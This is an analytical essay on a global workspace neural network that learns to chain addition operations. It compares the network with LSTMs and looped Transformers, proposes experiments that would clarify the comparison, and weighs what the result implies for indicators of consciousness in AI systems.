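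An LSTM works serially, and other experiments suggest that it can handle this sort of arithmetic. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 500. Their best LSTMs scored 100% on both simple modular arithmetic and a task that required moving step by step around a ring. The best Transformers scored 24% and 62% on these tasks, where random guessing would score 20%. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) also reports that traditional recurrent networks easily learn to count beyond their training range. However, in the tasks used by Delétang and colleagues, the input gives each step explicitly, whereas the LSTM in the addition task received the left addend as a single number, with no cue to process it one unit at a time.

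The left addends may also have been too small to favour counting over memorising. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) reports an experiment that trained each network on a single example, such as ten a's to be turned into ten b's. That example fits both memorising (always write ten b's) and counting (write as many b's as there are a's). With an example of length 10, no run of a plain LSTM consistently followed the counting rule, and the LSTMs leaned towards memorising. With length 30, 97% of runs counted, and with length 40 all of them did. Transformers memorised at every length. Left addends that stop at 9 may therefore fall in the range where an LSTM tends to memorise if its design allows it.

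Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen argue that their model can learn a procedure instead of a list of inputs and outputs because its structure represents each step explicitly. This is a reasonable defence of building structure into a model. A child who counts up already knows the number sequence and only has to work out how to use it. The experiment shows that a router can do something similar.

In his article for French neuroscientists, VanRullen calls improving AI's abilities a clear way to show that global workspace theory is viable. An improvement would show this only if it came from the workspace, but here it could come entirely from the ready-made increment operation and a loss that discourages the LSTMs and Transformers from counting. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen say they are exploring losses that encourage multi-step solutions, which could make the comparison more informative.

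### Scratchpads and looped Transformers

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen compare the workspace to a scratchpad, the text in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They also compare it to Coconut, which feeds a language model's internal state back in as its next input without turning it into words. In all three, an intermediate result becomes the input to later steps. But the workspace replaces each number with the next and cannot return to an earlier one, whereas a scratchpad keeps every earlier step and, they note, Coconut allows backtracking.

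The LSTM and the Transformer in the comparison were tiny, had no scratchpad, and learned from scratch on fewer than 90 problems. Their failures show nothing about the limits of current frontier models, which are far larger, have trained on huge amounts of text, and can write out long chains of steps.

The looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth Transformer, is a more informative comparison. It passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a longer problem, as the workspace model does, but it has no built-in workspace. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on final answers alone. On parity (judging whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s), their network trained on up to 20 digits and stayed nearly perfect beyond 40. On binary addition, it was almost perfect ten digits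 past its training range, where ordinary Transformers failed. However, they gave the network the number of loops each problem needed during training, whereas the router had to learn when to stop.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, did without that help. Their networks learned facts linking pairs of entities, then followed chains of these facts to a final entity. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, the best networks could follow chains of 19 when allowed more loops. Looping also let a network combine two facts it had never used in a chain during training, which a standard Transformer could not do. With too many loops, the networks became less confident in the right answer.

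Looping does not always give the best results. Chen found that it let a network solve larger problems on the graph task, but on nested true-or-false expressions a fixed-depth Transformer with about six times the parameters did slightly better, with 97% accuracy beyond the training range against 95%. Some of the strongest results also required more than looping. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent Transformer on networks of modular sums with up to 32 variables, and it solved problems several times larger perfectly. They supervised its intermediate steps and made it convert its internal state into discrete symbols to keep that state from drifting over many loops. The one-hot workspace model starts with a clean code for each digit, which may account for some of its advantage.

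Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside two looped networks, one of which resembles the workspace. In that network, of the kind that Fan and colleagues trained, one position held the current intermediate result, much like the workspace's running total, and updated it on every loop while attention moved to the next operation. In the other, of the kind that Kohli and colleagues trained, the intermediate results moved along the sequence, so a network can chain operations without a single shared location. Liang and colleagues also found that both networks could sometimes use shortcuts to answer longer problems correctly without representing every intermediate result. Good extrapolation alone therefore does not prove that a network works step by step.

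Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, come closest to testing a bottleneck separately. They trained five versions of one small Transformer to find which of two points a path leads to, using paths of 3 to 6 links, and tested them on paths of 7 to 12. The two versions that fed their internal states back in, as Coconut does, generalised best. One had access to the original problem when answering, while the other had only six internal vectors. The restricted version did slightly better on longer paths and showed clearer signs of searching step by step. Most of the benefit seems to come from feeding states back in, with a little more from the narrow channel. The version that wrote out its steps did worst on the longer paths, so a scratchpad does not guarantee generalisation, at least in a network this small.

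### Experiments that would settle it

The easiest experiment would be to repeat the generalisation tests on the MNIST model, which has to learn its increment. The left addends held out of the router's training would also have to be held out of the increment module's training. If the advantage over the standard networks shrank, much of the original advantage would be due to the hand-built increment.

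Retraining the LSTM with a loss that counts only the last step would remove the reward for answering early. Giving it a series of "add one" signals instead of a single number would remove the need to count. If either change let it extrapolate as well as the workspace model, the original gap would reflect how the researchers posed the task. The comparison should also include a looped Transformer and left addends well above 9, with enough time steps to count them out.

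None of these changes isolates the workspace. To do so, one could keep the router and the hand-built increment but connect the modules directly, with the increment module feeding its result back to itself and then to the output. This network would probably do just as well, because it has only one operation to repeat. A workspace should help when there are many operations to recombine, because ten modules need 90 one-way connections to reach one another directly but only 20 through a shared store. One could test this with operations such as adding one, doubling and subtracting three, in orders that did not appear in training.

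Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, offer a template for this comparison. They compared single undivided networks with modular ones. Some modular networks learned which module to use, and others were given the correct choice. Supplying the correct choice helped, mainly when a task involved many different rules. Modular networks that had to learn the choice did only slightly better than undivided ones. The modules in their experiments always had to learn their operations, whereas the one-hot model has perfect modules and learns only the routing. Testing every combination of learned or hand-built modules and learned or supplied routing, with and without a shared store, would show how much the workspace contributes.

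## What the result says about consciousness in AI systems

Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness often look for features that a theory of consciousness describes. The addition network has several features from global workspace theory, and it chains operations, which Sackur and Dehaene linked to conscious control in people. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen claim only that it captures "some basic aspects" of the theory. How much we can learn about consciousness from this network depends on which features matter and how the trained network uses them.

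### Four indicators of a workspace

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew up an influential list of such features in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, whose 19 authors include VanRullen and Kanai. They derived indicator properties from several scientific theories, and each property counts as evidence of consciousness if the theory it comes from is right. They read global workspace theory as a theory of phenomenal consciousness, but others take it to concern only access consciousness, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out.

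Butlin and his co-authors derived four indicators from global workspace theory, each more demanding than the one before. They consider a system that meets more of them a better candidate for consciousness. They returned to the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), where they use indicators to inform degrees of belief about whether particular systems are conscious, rather than to pass or fail them.

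| Indicator | What it requires | The addition network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modules | Several specialised systems that can work in parallel | Has them, but uses them in turn |
| Limited workspace | Less capacity than the modules feeding it have together, and attention that selects what enters | Small enough, but contents hardly compete |
| Global broadcast | Content available to all modules, including those that take in outside information | The input module never receives it |
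| State-dependent attention | Selection that depends on the system's state, so that the workspace can query modules in succession | Queries modules in succession, but on a fixed schedule |

The network meets the first indicator only in a limited sense. Its equations allow all three modules to work during the same time step, but the trained router almost fully opens one gate at a time. In the one-hot model, two of the three modules only copy the digit they receive.

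The second indicator partly concerns size. In the MNIST model, the modules' codes contain 32 numbers in total (12 for the image, 10 for the output digit and 10 for the result of the increment), while the workspace has 10. But a bottleneck matters because different contents have to compete for it. At the first step, only the input module has a digit to send. After that, the increment and output modules both work on the number already in the workspace, so the router might select between keeping a 5 and turning it into a 6, but never between two unrelated contents.

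The network lacks global broadcast as Butlin and colleagues define it. They require information to flow back to the input modules and influence their processing, but the equation for the addition network's input module has no term for the workspace. Adding this feedback to the MNIST model would be fairly easy, since its training already produced a decoder that turns the workspace's content into an image code. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen did not connect that decoder to the input module during addition.

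The fourth indicator is state-dependent attention, which Butlin and colleagues describe as the content of the workspace or the modules affecting what enters the workspace next. They expect this to let a system query one module after another. The router does query modules in succession, but it receives only the left addend. Its memory could also count as part of the system's state, but that memory goes through the same values whatever digit the network is working on. A system can therefore chain operations without state-dependent attention, at least when the number of steps is known in advance.

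### Testing how modules use a workspace

Even a system with all four indicators might make little use of its workspace. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) list the addition network among models that researchers have evaluated by performance and ablation (disabling a part to see what fails). They argue that such evaluations can show that a workspace helps, but not how the modules use it. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen did not report an ablation of the workspace, but besides measuring performance, they plotted the workspace's content at every step.

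He and Wu illustrate the problem with two modules, one that stores who holds each object and one that stores where each person is. Suppose the network correctly answers "Where is the football?" but fails when the modules cannot communicate. The first module may have sent the holder's name, which the second used to look up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is what global workspace theory describes. Alternatively, the first module may have sent the finished answer, which the second merely passed on, a process they call relay.

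To tell the two apart, He and Wu run the network on one set of facts, the recipient, and replace one module's message with the message it wrote for another set, the donor. The recipient's facts put Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor's facts give the football to Bill and put him in the kitchen. The possible answers after the transplant are:

| What the second module does | Answer |
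| --- | --- |
| Ignores the transplanted message | room |
| Relays the donor's answer | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill among its own facts | hospital |

In a more common version of this test, relay and recombination predict the same answer. He and Wu chose only cases where all three answers differ. They first tried the test on four small networks, each built either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases.

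He and Wu's main model, AFGW, is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It has four modules, two of which can read facts, and the modules can communicate only through the workspace. He and Wu trained it on final answers, without specifying what the modules should send. Four trained copies answered 98% of new questions that required both kinds of fact. After a transplant, they gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without one.

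He and Wu also traced how the message has this effect. The answering module uses queries to search its own facts, and the transplanted message changes those queries from Jeff to Bill. When they left the transplant in place but restored the original queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. Putting the changed queries into an otherwise untouched run reproduced the transplant's effect just as often.

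Other workspace models behaved quite differently. He and Wu trained two models with the same design on different data. While training one of them, they randomly changed the answering module's facts, so that only the other module could work out the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly and failed without the workspace. But after a transplant, the model trained on the changed facts relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model gave the recombined answer in all 512.

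In another design, one module could read all the facts. Two models of this kind answered every test question correctly but hardly used the broadcast. When He and Wu blanked out everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Transplanting a donor's broadcast changed no answers.

These results are strong evidence that having a workspace is different from using it. They come mostly from small models and invented worlds with four objects, four people and four places, where He and Wu could control every route information might take. He and Wu also ran the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model, at a point where it looks up a name in a table. The transplant raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128 (55%), a clear effect but far below 97%.

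### A transplant in the addition network

He and Wu did not run their test on the addition network, but the network's equations are enough to work out the result. Suppose the one-hot model is computing 3 + 2 and has made one increment, so its workspace holds 3. Suppose that content is then replaced with 7, the workspace's content at the same step of 1 + 6. The network will answer 5 if the replacement has no effect, 7 if it relays the answer to 1 + 6, and 9 if it continues the chain from the new content.

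With the correct gates fully open, the runs look like this:

| Time step | Gate open in 3 + 2 | Workspace in 3 + 2 | Workspace in 1 + 6 | Workspace in 3 + 2 with transplant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | input | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | increment | 3 | 7 | 3, replaced by 7 |
| 2 | increment | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | increment | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | output | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The network answers 9 because the router will open the increment gate twice more whatever the workspace holds, which turns the transplanted 7 into a 9. The transplant affects the answer because the network receives the right addend only at the first step and no module stores it elsewhere.

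In He and Wu's terms, 9 is the recombined answer because it combines the donor's 6 with the recipient's instruction to add three. But this recombination is simpler than AFGW's, where the message changes which fact a module retrieves. The transplant in the addition network changes the number that the increment module works on, but not which module works next.

The design guarantees this result, so it is also less informative than the 97.2% figure. Both problems use the same gates up to the transplant, so the altered run becomes identical to an ordinary run of 3 + 6, and any version of the network that gets 3 + 6 right would pass.

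A better test for the MNIST model would use a 7 reached differently, such as by five increments in 5 + 2. The three predictions would again be 5, 7 and 9. The learned increment module might not treat this 7 like one reached in a single increment, because it was trained without targets for the intermediate content. If the network still answered 9, that would suggest the workspace represents 7 in much the same way however the network reached it.

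### Finding a workspace in an unfamiliar network

He and Wu's transplant requires knowing which part of a network carries the message. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a way to search for a workspace when nobody has labelled one. For any group of units, he measures how strongly the rest of the network can drive the group and how strongly the group can affect the rest. He also checks whether the patterns of activity that the rest of the network can drive in the group are the same ones that affect the rest. Without this check, a group made up of good receivers and good senders could look like a workspace even if nothing passed from the receivers to the senders.

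Kanai combines these measures with how many distinct patterns the group can pass on and how widely it connects different modules. In a simulated network of 64 units, he planted a four-unit workspace and several decoys. On a simpler measure of access, a decoy made of separate receivers and senders scored 4.107, against 3.074 for the planted workspace. On Kanai's combined measure, the decoy scored 0.245 and the planted workspace scored 3.242, the highest of all 635,376 possible groups of four units.

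The search would be unnecessary in the addition network, because the modules can communicate only through the workspace. The measure of breadth would still reveal that three of the nine possible routes from a sender through the workspace to a receiver carry nothing, because they end at the input module. The nine routes include those from each of the three modules back to itself.

Kanai says that mediation alone cannot establish phenomenal consciousness. His combined score does not measure consciousness, since in brain recordings from four macaques it was higher under deep anaesthesia than when the animals were awake. The score rose because activity became stronger, even though the match between incoming and outgoing patterns got worse. His model also does not yet explain how contents compete or why access to the workspace is serial, and any account of chaining would need to explain both.

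### Support for the theory, or too easy to build?

The addition network can be read as supporting global workspace theory's account of what a workspace does. Its router learned from correct sums to pass a number between modules that have no direct connection, which shows that a workspace can support chaining operations. But the experiment can't establish whether a workspace is necessary, and looped Transformers chain operations without a built-in one.

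The opposite reading is that chaining is too easy to build to be evidence of consciousness. Few people would think the addition network is conscious, and a pocket calculator can chain operations too. The same worry applies to the workspace itself. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) describes two neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, a system that already meets the theory's functional criteria.

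I think these readings are compatible. A person's ability to chain operations on a digit may help show whether they consciously saw it. But people share many other features that a small network lacks, so the same ability need not distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, consider this objection and another, that very small networks could meet the conditions of global workspace theory. They still argue that if the theory is true, people could easily build phenomenally conscious AI systems with existing technology. Their candidates are language agents, programs that use a language model to act on observations, beliefs and plans stored as text.

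Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the agents that Park and colleagues built for Smallville, a simulated town. These agents keep everything in a single memory, so their information does not have to compete for a workspace. They propose giving the agents separate modules for perceptions, beliefs, and desires and plans. At regular intervals, a selection function would let up to 50 items into a central workspace: the ten most salient perceptions, and 40 beliefs, desires or plans ranked by importance, recency and relevance to the current situation. The workspace would use these items to make coherent plans and choose actions, then send the results back to the modules that store beliefs and plans.

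This design would meet the conditions that they consider necessary and sufficient under the theory:

- The system has modules that work in parallel.
- Their contents compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace influence which contents win.
- The workspace maintains and manipulates its contents, including by making them more coherent.
- It broadcasts the results to enough of the modules, though not necessarily all.

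The last condition is more lenient than the one from Butlin and colleagues, and the addition network might meet it, since two of its three modules can receive the workspace's content. The network would still fail on competition, because its workspace does not influence what enters it. It would also fail on maintenance and manipulation, because the modules do both instead of the workspace.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach their conditions partly through thought experiments. For example, they imagine a conscious system that gains a module which sends information to the workspace but receives none back. This would hardly make the system unconscious, so they conclude that broadcast need not reach every module. I find this method less convincing for a system built from scratch. A person might remain conscious after losing any one of several features, but that doesn't show that a system lacking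 all of them would be conscious.

They reply to both objections by asking what further condition is missing. They consider the capacities to represent things, think, act as an agent and have a point of view, and argue that language agents have these capacities or could easily acquire them. Very small networks plausibly lack some of them. They could therefore deny that the addition network is conscious without giving up their argument about language agents. But this reply also means that, even on their account, chaining through a workspace does not settle whether a system is conscious.

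In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats something like access consciousness as trivially present in most recent AI systems and some older ones, because they use the results of some computations as input to others. Using results this way is close to the definition of chaining. By this standard, the addition network has something like access consciousness, and so do the LSTM and the Transformer that it outperformed.

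VanRullen thinks phenomenal consciousness requires grounding, which he describes as learned knowledge of how a system's sensory, motor and internal representations relate. A person's idea of chocolate, for instance, is tied to its look, smell and taste as well as to other words. He argues that current language models lack this grounding, even when they process images, because they are built around language. He calls his assumptions reasonable but unproven and does not claim that grounding is sufficient for consciousness.

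The MNIST model has slight grounding, since it learned to connect images of digits with their labels, but it has never acted in the world. The one-hot model has no such link, yet it adds more accurately. A model can therefore get better at chaining without getting closer to what VanRullen considers necessary for experience. He writes that projects implementing parts of global workspace theory aim to improve AI performance, not to create consciousness, though he allows that some form of experience could emerge in such systems.

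He also considers the possibility that systems that are not conscious cannot have some advanced abilities, which he calls conscious supremacy. His candidates include deliberate, step-by-step thought. The addition network is weak evidence against this for the simplest chains. If the network is not conscious, then repeating a known operation a set number of times does not require consciousness. The network is not evidence against conscious supremacy for tasks in which each result determines the next step, because its router never receives the results.
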